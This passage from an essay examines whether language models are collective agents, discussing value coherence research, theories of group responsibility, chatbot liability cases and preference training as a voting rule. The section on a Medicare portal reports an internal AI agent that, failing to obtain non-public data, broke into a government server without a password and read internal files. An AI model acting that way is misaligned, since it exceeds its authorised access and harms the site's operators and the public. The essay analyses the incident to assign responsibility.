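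Their test of a single ranking is stricter than counting cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with ordinary random noise, it would pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. All seven models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. A model can break the rule without forming a cycle, which partly explains why this result is compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Some violations were cycles, though. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

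The researchers then fitted a mixture, in which a model picks one of up to five rankings at random and follows it with some noise. In most cases this predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were clearest on half-lives and moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues call the result a "parliament of thoughts" and attribute it to the millions of writers and many raters whose values go into a model.

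Two of their findings make that origin less certain. First, some models also had several rankings of American cities by size. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, and presumably no group of writers believes that Denver is nearly as big as New York. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and the moral rankings may partly reflect the same confusion. Second, Gemma 4 31B broke the rule on moral dilemmas although the analysis found only one ranking in its answers, so a mixture of rankings can't be the only cause.

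The public's votes on the same dilemmas also split into several rankings. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, prioritized protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 percent, prioritized protecting doctors, executives and other people of high status. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the largest human one (a correlation of 0.68) and left out the others. The model behaves like a group that avoids contradictions by always following its largest faction. The older Gemma 3 12B had two main rankings, and neither matched these two human ones.

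Calling the mixture a "parliament" overstates what it shows, because picking a ranking at random for each comparison never produces a common position. If the rankings do come from contributors, they are better evidence that a model is a mere aggregate than that it is a group agent.

### Whether reasoning or guidelines repair contradictions

Reasoning before answering might let a model revise its provisional answers, as a committee revises its provisional votes. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning. "Never falls" is the share of lines that pass their test, and "clear trend" is the share with a statistically significant trend.

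| Model | Never falls: off → on | Clear trend: off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Reasoning greatly improved the GPT-5.4 models' scores, made little difference to two other models' and lowered GLM-4.5's. The share of lines with a clear trend fell in all six models. Reasoning may therefore have raised some scores by making models give the same answer on every rung, which produces flat lines, rather than by making them more responsive to how good each rung was.

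Ajayi and colleagues argue that reasoning brings out values a model already has but doesn't create coherence where there is none. They point out that reasoning helped least on topics such as religion, where the models were least coherent and people disagree most in their writing. But only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, and GPT-5.4's improvement on that topic, from 7 to 10 percent, was one extra line out of 30.

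The comparison with a committee is also incomplete, because the models answered each question separately and couldn't check new answers against earlier ones. A closer experiment would show a model its answers to related questions and let it revise any of them.

Reasoning can also make a model easier to sway. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), GPT-4o gave way to appeals to moral authority in 32 percent of the relevant cases when it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, and in 56 percent when there was no limit on length, against a baseline of 10 percent. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning made models 10 to 14 percent less sensitive to cues about the economy, social norms and hierarchy, but 13 percent more sensitive to cues about risk.

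There is better evidence that post-training as a whole makes a model's opinions more uniform. Aldahoul and colleagues scored answers to 46 policy questions as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, and measured inconsistency by the variance of the scores. The median American voter had a variance of about 0.79, which means 73 percent of their answers fell on the same side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or about 81 percent. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while their post-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

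This fits the idea that post-training organizes a collection of views, but it fits the idea that post-training selects one character equally well, since all three models ended up close to strong Democrats. Raters who mostly lean the same way could produce that uniformity without resolving any conflict between views. A mixed set of opinions also need not be contradictory, since a voter can consistently oppose both abortion and private gun ownership.

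Written guidelines could make a model's values more consistent than ratings do, because a document that puts honesty above kindness can settle conflicts between them the same way every time. The comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues doesn't separate the effect of guidelines from that of the rest of post-training. A developer could isolate the guidelines' effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they learn from the document, then counting the contradictions in their answers to connected questions.

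### A test that could separate the views

Researchers would learn more from where a model contradicts itself than from how often it does. They could ask many people sets of connected questions and pick out the sets on which the majority answers contradict each other even though most individuals are consistent. They would then ask a model the same questions many times, each in a separate conversation, and check whether its most frequent answers contradict each other on the same sets. For open-ended answers, they could borrow a method from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which translates a model's replies to connected moral questions into logical statements and looks for conflicts between them.

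The comparison needs to control for difficulty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, so a model might contradict itself more where people are divided simply because the questions are hard. Researchers should match each set with another in which the votes were just as close but the majorities didn't conflict. The direction of a contradiction is also informative, because a cycle among three options can run either way, and a model that forms cycles at random will match the human direction only about half the time.

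If the model is a mere aggregate, it should contradict itself mainly on the sets where majorities conflict, and in the same direction. If it is an organized group agent, it should rarely contradict itself, whether or not majorities conflict. If it is a single character, its contradictions should depend on that character's weaknesses and have no special connection with majorities. Testing the same model before and after post-training would also show whether post-training removes the contradictions that a base model inherits from its contributors.

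All the models in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* gave fully consistent answers to four questions about equality between men and women, but those questions were close to restatements of one another. Majorities are unlikely to conflict on such similar questions, so the answers can't distinguish between the views. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates that about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide people among rankings of three options produce a cycle. Under the assumptions of its proof, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows, which makes long lists of options the best place to look for one.

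Survey respondents are also not the people who wrote the training text. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a small model on text from simulated writers whose opinions they choose, much as Abreu and colleagues did with writers who had partly false beliefs. They could then change only the balance of opinion and see whether the model's contradictions change with it.

Nobody seems to have run this test. Chawla and colleagues have votes from people and models on the same moral dilemmas, but they compare overall rankings and don't check whether people and models show the same cycles. Ford and colleagues suggest asking people their questions about flights and hotels too, to see whether people and models fail on the same comparisons.

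There is some indirect evidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that when models classify texts, they disagree with people and with one another mostly on texts that people also disagree about. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) finds that models are uncertain about the same aspects of legal judgments as human readers are. The mere-aggregate view predicts these results, but so does almost any other view, because any careful reader will be uncertain about an ambiguous text, however they were trained.

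## Who is responsible for what a model does

Having inconsistent values doesn't excuse anyone from responsibility. A judge who contradicts herself is still responsible for her rulings, and a company whose departments pursue opposite policies is still responsible for what they do. But a language model may be unable to bear responsibility for anything, however consistent its values are. In that case, either people or companies are to blame for what it does, or nobody is.

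### When a group itself is to blame

List and Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible, whether it is a person or a group. *Beyond Personhood* quotes them from their 2011 book:

- The agent faces a significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It can judge the options, because it understands them and has access to the relevant evidence.
- It controls which option it takes.

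A dog that bites a postman does not meet the second condition. Many companies do meet it, in List's view, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what the company may do. Outsiders can also give a company moral reasons and get reasons in reply, which they can't do with a dog or a flood.

List argues that blaming a company differs from blaming its staff, because members answer for a group's action only if they carried it out knowingly and freely, authorized it as directors or owners, or designed the organization that produced it. Their combined responsibility can be less than the harm seems to warrant. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost two hundred people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, the captain assumed they were shut, and managers ashore had dismissed requests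 for a warning light. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet no court held anyone responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Pettit and List think the company itself should have answered for it, for example by paying a fine or losing its permission to operate.

A group can also act on a judgment that none of its members holds, as the workers did when they gave up their pay rise to buy a safety guard. It would be odd to blame the members for that judgment.

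List adapts a definition of a responsibility gap from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap arises when something that can act, but that nobody treats as responsible, does harm for which no one else is fully responsible, and a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The ferry company fits this definition. But a gap alone doesn't make the thing that did the harm responsible, just as a hurricane isn't responsible for its damage merely because no person is. An agent must also meet the three conditions for responsibility.

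### List's proposal for AI and its critics

AI systems can also create gaps in responsibility. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system might miss a tumor even though its designers, its owner and the doctor who used it all took reasonable care. List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance and war, only if the system is itself fit to bear responsibility or someone else takes on full liability for what it does. A system is fit to bear responsibility if it can judge right and wrong and act on its judgment.

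Developers could try to meet the first condition by writing moral rules into a system or by training it on examples of good decisions. List expects rules to be easier to check but extremely hard to write. He thinks training would capture human judgment better but be harder to verify in advance. For systems that can't meet the first condition, he suggests strict liability, under which an owner or operator pays for harm even without being at fault, as food companies already do. Owners would have a reason to choose safe systems and buy insurance, and nobody could escape liability by handing a risky decision to a machine.

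Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both conditions. The first condition could keep useful machines out of hospitals. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, and a system that made fewer mistakes would save lives even if it had no grasp of morality. Regulators could still monitor it and take it off the market.

List would allow such a system under the second condition, so this objection matters only if the second condition fails as well. Da Silva argues that it does, because strict liability makes someone pay for harm she is assumed not to be fully responsible for, and so assigns too much responsibility instead of too little. A company director agreed to answer for the company when she took the job, but nobody has the same relation to an AI system. If a developer agrees to answer for one, this is ordinary corporate liability, and AI needs no special rule.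 Da Silva suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate injured patients without declaring anyone liable.

Strict liability is less unfair than it looks. The patient with the missed tumor isn't at fault either, so some innocent party has to bear the cost, and a company that sells the system can spread it over all its customers. If developers pay into the insurance fund in proportion to the harm their systems do, the fund works much like strict liability. If taxpayers fund it instead, developers have less reason to be careful. Da Silva is more convincing when he says that the second condition leads back to ordinary companies. This weakens the case for a rule specific to AI, but it helps the patient, because a company can be found and has money to pay.

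Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that robots or collectives are morally responsible, a position List notes is contrary to his own. In a 2019 article, they argue that a robot could have every ability that responsibility requires and still not be responsible, because of its history. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks responsibility depends partly on how an agent came by its values. If a hypnotist gave a gentle woman a murderer's values overnight, she wouldn't be responsible for acting on them, since she had no chance to examine or reject them. In a similar way, designers give a robot its goals and members give a collective its goals.

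Post-training fits this description fairly well, because a developer can train a model on a written list of values without the model's agreement. A child doesn't choose her first values either, but she gradually becomes able to examine them and drop some. A model can criticize its own guidelines when a user asks it to, but the criticism changes its weights only if the developer trains on it. A company does better by this standard because it can revise its policies through its own procedures. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument therefore seems stronger for language models than for the organizations that the collective view compares them to.

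### What contributors answer for

According to List, people who design an AI system, operate it or authorize its use can share responsibility for its actions. People whose writing was used to train the model do none of these things. Someone who explained a security flaw on a web forum in 2015 didn't know that a model would learn from her post, couldn't foresee what it would do and had no way to stop it. She was deciding whether to help another reader. Similarly, people who write books about locks don't share the guilt when a locksmith who learned from their books commits a burglary.

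One exception is someone who posts pages designed to make future models leak passwords, because she intends the harm and has a little control over whether it happens. But she is responsible for sabotage, and would be just as responsible if the model had no other contributors.

Contributors may have a better claim to credit. On a collective account of creation with AI, users, contributors and even the model may all have helped to create a picture or text, so it is a mistake to look for a single creator. Each share depends on how different the result would have been without the contribution, how much control the contributor had over the result, how original her contribution was, how much time she spent and whether she was pursuing an aim of her own. All of these count for less if she contributed only indirectly.

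By this standard, a man whose cat photographs are among millions in the training data deserves practically no credit for a model's picture of a cat, because the picture would have looked the same without him. An illustrator with a distinctive style has a real, if distant, claim when a user asks for a picture in that style, and so does a programmer when a model nearly reproduces their solution. A computer scientist at Texas A&M University complained that Copilot, a programming assistant, produced large chunks of his copyrighted code without naming him. Developers rarely help to create a particular picture in this sense, but they are responsible for general tendencies they can affect, such as how often a model produces racist pictures.

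Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues point out in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that carelessness can be enough for blame, but credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. They are mainly concerned with users. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief without checking it deserves blame for any made-up cases in it and little credit for its good paragraphs.

People whose writing was used to train a model may deserve credit for its good answers without deserving blame for its bad ones. A journalist who spent months on an investigation may deserve some credit when a model gives a good answer based on it. She deserves no blame when her work contributes to an answer that misleads someone, because she wasn't careless about what the model would do. It is therefore consistent for writers to ask AI companies for payment while accepting no responsibility for what the models do.

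In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, Bozenhard (2026) uses "inspirational responsibility" to mean creators' responsibility for how they use other creators' work. James Joyce deserves praise for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, a plagiarist deserves blame, and both can give reasons for what they did. Bozenhard argues that an AI model can't deserve praise or blame, or give reasons for what it did, because it isn't a person. He sees this difference as a promising basis for a right to restrict AI training that would still leave people free to learn from one another.

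But a photographer can answer for what a camera copies, even though the camera can't. The staff who choose a model's training text can likewise give their reasons for including a novel or a collection of misogynistic jokes. Bozenhard anticipates this reply and worries that responsibility might then be spread so widely that there is too much of it, a problem the philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls an abundance of responsibility. This worry seems exaggerated, since the people who choose training text mostly work for one company and report to its managers.

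### Whose word a chatbot gives

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

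Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ruled that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The ruling didn't depend on what kind of program the chatbot was. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

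Many philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy through which a company or a person makes assertions and promises. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* accepts this for purchases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes her the apology. But Löhr argues that a proxy account can't cover everything a sophisticated chatbot says.

Löhr imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. She tells it to turn on the oven at six, and comes home to a cold dinner. Amazon can reply that the device isn't defective, because it sold her one that makes mistakes while it learns. Yet if the device agreed to heat the dinner, she seems entitled to hold someone to that. A promise creates an obligation to the person who receives it. An assertion does too, in a way, because the speaker owes it to the hearer to have good grounds. When no one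 bears these obligations, there is what Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we could deal with it by extending the idea of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or by concluding that chatbots never promise or assert anything, which would leave us without words for what they do.

The cold dinner is a weak counterexample to the proxy account. If a trainee brings a customer the wrong soup, the restaurant still owes her the one she ordered. Moffatt's case also shows that a tribunal can ask whether a company took reasonable care over its chatbot without asking whether anyone at the company foresaw the particular sentence. Löhr is more persuasive about small matters. If Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, its owner may want an apology from Alexa but won't expect one from Amazon.

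Making chatbots responsible for larger promises would leave users with little recourse when those promises are broken. If Chalmers is right that a user talks to a thread, whatever made the promise may exist only as long as the conversation, while the company will still exist next year.

However, companies aren't always held liable for what their models say. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court in 2025 rejected a libel claim by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and didn't believe the story, and the court found no negligence by OpenAI. An airline that answers questions about its own fares invites far more reliance than a developer whose general assistant carries such warnings. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, so the law could still develop differently.

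The contributors had no part in either dispute. A traveler who once explained an airline's refund policy on a forum was writing for that forum's readers. She owed them an honest account of what she knew, but she promised nothing to a customer who later talked to a chatbot.

### The break-in at a Medicare portal

Responsibility is harder to assign when a model acts as well as talks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case, largely from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a request to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without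 a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about a day and a half later.

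The agent presumably learned how servers work and how people break into them from text by programmers and security researchers. These contributors are in the same position as the woman who explained a security flaw in 2015. They didn't run the agent, authorize it or know that it existed, and it would very probably have known the same techniques if any one of them had written nothing.

The agent was running inside OpenAI, so it had no user in the ordinary sense. Whoever set the task asked for something harmless. A customer who made the same request would have had no reason to expect a break-in. She would share the blame only if, say, the agent had asked whether to get around the password and she had agreed.

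The model itself is a more serious candidate for responsibility. It faced a significant choice, because it could have reported that the data weren't public. It also had some control over the outcome. *Beyond Personhood* argued in 2024 that a system that writes "action A is better than action B" may have no power to bring about A, but this agent could act on the server. It is doubtful that the model met the second condition. Today's assistants can explain why it is wrong to break into a government server, but this doesn't show that an agent without the usual safeguards could give that reason any weight while pursuing a task.

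Even if the agent met all three conditions, it is unclear how anyone could hold it responsible. *Beyond Personhood* points out that holding an agent responsible involves a response, such as a penalty, that aims to change its later conduct. OpenAI can retrain the model, but it would do much the same to fix a faulty program that wasn't responsible for anything. The model also can't compensate anyone.

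OpenAI designed the agent, authorized its use and ran it, which are the three roles that make people responsible for an AI system. The company said the agent was an internal model without the safeguards it applies to its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted this particular break-in. Andreas Matthias, who described the responsibility gap in 2004, argued that manufacturers can't be responsible for behavior of learning machines that they can't predict. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, and it doesn't excuse OpenAI, because a company that gives an agent access to public websites without the usual safeguards can foresee that the agent may misuse one of those sites, even if nobody can predict which one.

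The four-week delay between documenting the break-in and reporting it was a human failure, and we don't need a theory of artificial agents to assign blame for it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its response. It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). A company can apologize, explain itself, pay and change its procedures, so Australians had someone to hold to account.

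By Himmelreich's definition, a small responsibility gap may remain. A person who broke into the portal on purpose would have done wrong deliberately, whereas OpenAI's staff seem to have been careless at most, and there is no sign that any human intended the break-in. This difference matters for punishment, since many crimes require intent, but much less for compensation or for preventing another case.

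### Whether "everyone" is an excuse

A developer that accepted the collective view might be tempted to blame humanity for what its model did. It could say that the model is a distillation of everyone who writes, so everyone should answer for it. OpenAI didn't blame humanity for what its agent did.

The developer would be just as responsible for what a model does even if the model were a group agent. On List and Pettit's theory, a group's responsibility is additional to that of the people who designed it, authorized its actions or carried them out. Blame doesn't shrink when more parties share it. If two men push a car off a cliff, for example, each can be fully to blame.

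If a court accepted the excuse, victims would still get nothing, because "everyone" has no money to pay them and no representative to answer their claims. Making a model a legal person could have the same effect if the developer gave it no money, much as a company can put a dangerous business into a subsidiary with few assets. To guard against this, List proposes backing an AI system's responsibility with assets, guarantees or insurance. Da Silva expects that the developer would hold these funds anyway, so the company that built the system would again bear the cost.

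*Beyond Personhood* proposes that we treat AI as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims settle what gets built and how, instead of searching for a moral agent inside the model. It argues that we should judge this process by its legitimacy. Someone who voted for the losing side can accept an election result because she accepted the procedure beforehand. The paper takes one requirement for legitimacy from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, that people must take an active part and commit themselves to the collective decision, and another from David Estlund, that the procedure must also be likely to produce good decisions.

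Current training falls well short of the first requirement. Most contributors never agreed to any procedure, and a rater who prefers one answer to another isn't voting for a rule that the developer will apply to everybody. In the Medicare case, a test of legitimacy would examine how OpenAI decided that internal agents could use public websites without the usual safeguards, and whether the people who run those websites had any say. Information Age reports that the break-in has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027, which could give website operators a say.

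Judging the process is useful alongside assigning blame because it can lead to changes before the next harm occurs, but it can't replace liability. A parliament that decides by a fair vote to build a dam still has to compensate the farmer whose land the dam floods.

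## Whose values a model is aligned with

Developers often say they want to align models with human values, but people disagree, so a model that follows some people's values will go against other people's. Who should have a say in a model's values is less obvious than who should have a say in building a dam, where a farmer whose land would be flooded clearly has a claim.

### Three groups with a claim

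Contributors have a claim because the model learned from their work. The case for counting them as members of a group agent is weak, so their claim is more like a supplier's claim to fair treatment, which doesn't usually include a say in what the buyer makes.

Raters and guideline writers each have far more influence on a model than most contributors do, and unlike most contributors, they know their judgments will shape it. But they have this role only because a developer chose them. Raters also have to follow the developer's instructions, so a vegetarian rater may have to pick the better of two steak recipes.

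The people a model affects include its users and many people who never use it, such as a small child whose parent follows an assistant's bad advice about diet, or a tenant whose landlord has an assistant write the eviction notice. Many political philosophers think people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. By that standard, the people a model affects have the best claim of the three groups, but they are also the hardest to ask, because the child can't fill in a survey and nobody has a list of the tenants.

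One person can belong to all three groups. A nurse in Lisbon may have written forum posts that a model was trained on, earn extra money as a rater, and work in a hospital that uses the model. But a model can match one group's opinions and not another's.

### Whose opinions models express

Researchers usually study whose values a model is aligned with by giving it questions from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compares nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for close answers. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

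On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback tended to agree with it less. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 for agreement with both liberals and very conservative people. The later text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. The models trained on feedback also leaned towards the views of educated and wealthy people. All nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, Mormons and widowed people.

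Those models are now obsolete. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times in English and compared each model's most frequent answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. On average, the models' answers were closer to those of people who were more educated, had higher incomes and were less religious. The largest gap was between countries. On a scale of closeness to the models from 0 to 1, Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Orthodox Christians, and people who felt comfortable on their income scored about 0.04 higher than those who found it hardest to manage.

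The models differed more than this, with average scores from 0.58 to 0.75. Opus 4.7 scored highest and tended to choose the middle of the scale. An answer in the middle of a five-point scale is never more than two steps from anyone's, so a model can score well this way without sharing many people's views.

Heavy internet users matched the models better than average, but so did people who spend little or no time online, and people in the countryside matched better than people in big cities. This suggests that the skew does not come mainly from who writes online. The raters may explain some of it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which reviews earlier research, notes that the opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of the demographic groups its raters came from. Guidelines may also matter, since most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer on the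 European questions about gender equality and same-sex couples.

A model's apparent politics also depend on the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire for Swiss parliamentary candidates, with questions such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage. The models clustered to the left of the parliament's center. Barmettler then gave leading models official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote. Eight models answered regularly, and most of those agreed most closely with centrist parties. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at about the same rate. GPT-5.4 voted with the actual majority on 47, though it may have learned some of the results from its training text. A left-leaning score on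 a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how a model would decide a particular case.

### Preference training as a vote

In preference training, raters choose between pairs of answers, and the developer usually fits a reward model to their choices. This is a second network that gives each answer y a score r(y). In the standard version, the scores predict that a rater will prefer y to another answer z with probability

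P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a predicted 50 percent chance of choosing either one. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without letting it change too much.

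This method treats disagreement as noise, as if there were one correct ranking that raters sometimes misread. When raters actually have different preferences, fitting the scores combines those preferences, as an election does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rules this process resembles. In the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, with three options, each voter gives two points to her favorite, one to her second choice and none to her last.

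At the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted share of wins against the others equals its actual share, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the answers by how often they win. This is also their Borda ranking, because an answer's Borda points are its wins added up over all voters and opponents.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colors.

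| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people: red, green, blue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Three people: blue, red, green | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Total points | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Red wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five prefer blue to red. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores predict that about 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 percent do. If a developer then trains the model hard enough towards high scores, it will nearly always answer red.

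Red is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, which favors compromises but can also favor bland answers over distinctive ones.

A developer may also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores, which looks like tidying the data. But the result then depends on how many one-to-one contests each option wins. Blue wins two, red wins one and green wins none, so this step puts blue first.

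### Fairness conditions and a proposed replacement

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, tests voting rules against conditions that a fair rule might have to meet. The standard method can break all of these:

| Condition | How the standard method can break it |
|---|---|
| An option that most voters rank first wins | Three of five people rank blue first, but red wins |
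| An option that beats every other one to one wins | Blue beats both red and green by three to two, but red wins |
| Adding a losing option doesn't change the winner | Without green, blue beats red by three to two, but with green, red wins |
| Adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the winner | If everyone ranks navy just below blue, adding navy makes blue win by 11 points to 9 |
| If everyone prefers one option to another, it gets the higher score | A single formula for scoring all answers may put the worse one higher |

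Near-copies are a practical problem because a model writes the answers that raters compare, and it can phrase the same advice in dozens of ways. The number of paraphrases in the comparison can affect which advice wins. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone has to define how similar two answers are.

A reward model can give the higher score to an answer that everybody likes less. This could not happen if every answer had its own separate score, but a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it applies one formula to all of them. Changing the formula to fix one score changes others. The formula with the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong because correcting it would worsen the fit to comparisons that are more common or involve larger differences.

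Written guidelines don't remove this problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each principle as a voter. One voter always prefers the more helpful answer, and another the less toxic one. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic can still get the higher score. They prove that this remains possible with some more flexible scoring formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree. They rule it out for linear formulas, but only under idealized assumptions, such as comparisons spread evenly over every kind of difference between answers. The proofs don't establish how often such failures happen in commercial models.

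Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability. If we draw one answer from this lottery and one from any other lottery, a random voter is at least as likely to prefer the first answer as the second. In the color example, the maximal lottery gives blue a probability of 1.

Majorities can instead form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. If red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red by the same margin, the maximal lottery chooses each color a third of the time. The standard method gives all three the same score, so chance differences in training may lead the model to favor one of them. A developer can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer to those of an opponent, usually a version of the model itself.

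Halpern and colleagues report another advantage of the maximal lottery. They judge a method by how far the average benefit to raters can fall short of the best achievable average. When raters choose their preferred answer very reliably, the standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the maximal lottery's. No method that uses only one anonymous comparison from each rater can improve much on the lottery's worst case.

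But a maximal lottery does little for minorities. The two people who rank blue last get blue every time, even if they hate it and the other three barely care. A single comparison doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each rater can, under certain assumptions, reveal much more about how preferences are distributed. A developer could then choose an answer that suits everyone fairly well over one that half the raters love and the other half dislike.

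### Why a more perceptive reward model can do worse

A reward model that notices more about each answer might seem bound to serve raters better. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that it can also make their disagreements harder to fit into one ranking. ("Representation" in their title means the features through which a reward model reads an answer, not the representation of people.)

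Suppose a user asks for advice and there are three possible answers. A is short and blunt, B is long and gentle, and C is short and gentle. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model based only on length scores A and C the same, so it predicts an even split between them, although raters favor C by two to one.

A reward model that also detects tone can tell all three apart, but no set of scores fits the raters' preferences. To predict a two-thirds majority, the model must score the majority's choice about 0.69 higher than the alternative. A would have to score that much higher than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero.

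Finer features therefore reduce the error from treating different answers as the same, but can increase the error from forcing a cycle into a ranking. Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. How much this matters for a commercial model depends on how often its raters' majorities form cycles. If they rarely do, finer features add little error of the second kind.

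Courts are in a similar position, because List and Pettit's theorem about judgments implies that a court that wants one coherent set of findings must sometimes overrule a majority of its judges. The judges know when they are doing this, but a reward model can hide a conflict between raters if its features are too coarse to represent what they disagree about. Nobody then has to decide whom to overrule.

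### Who gains and who loses

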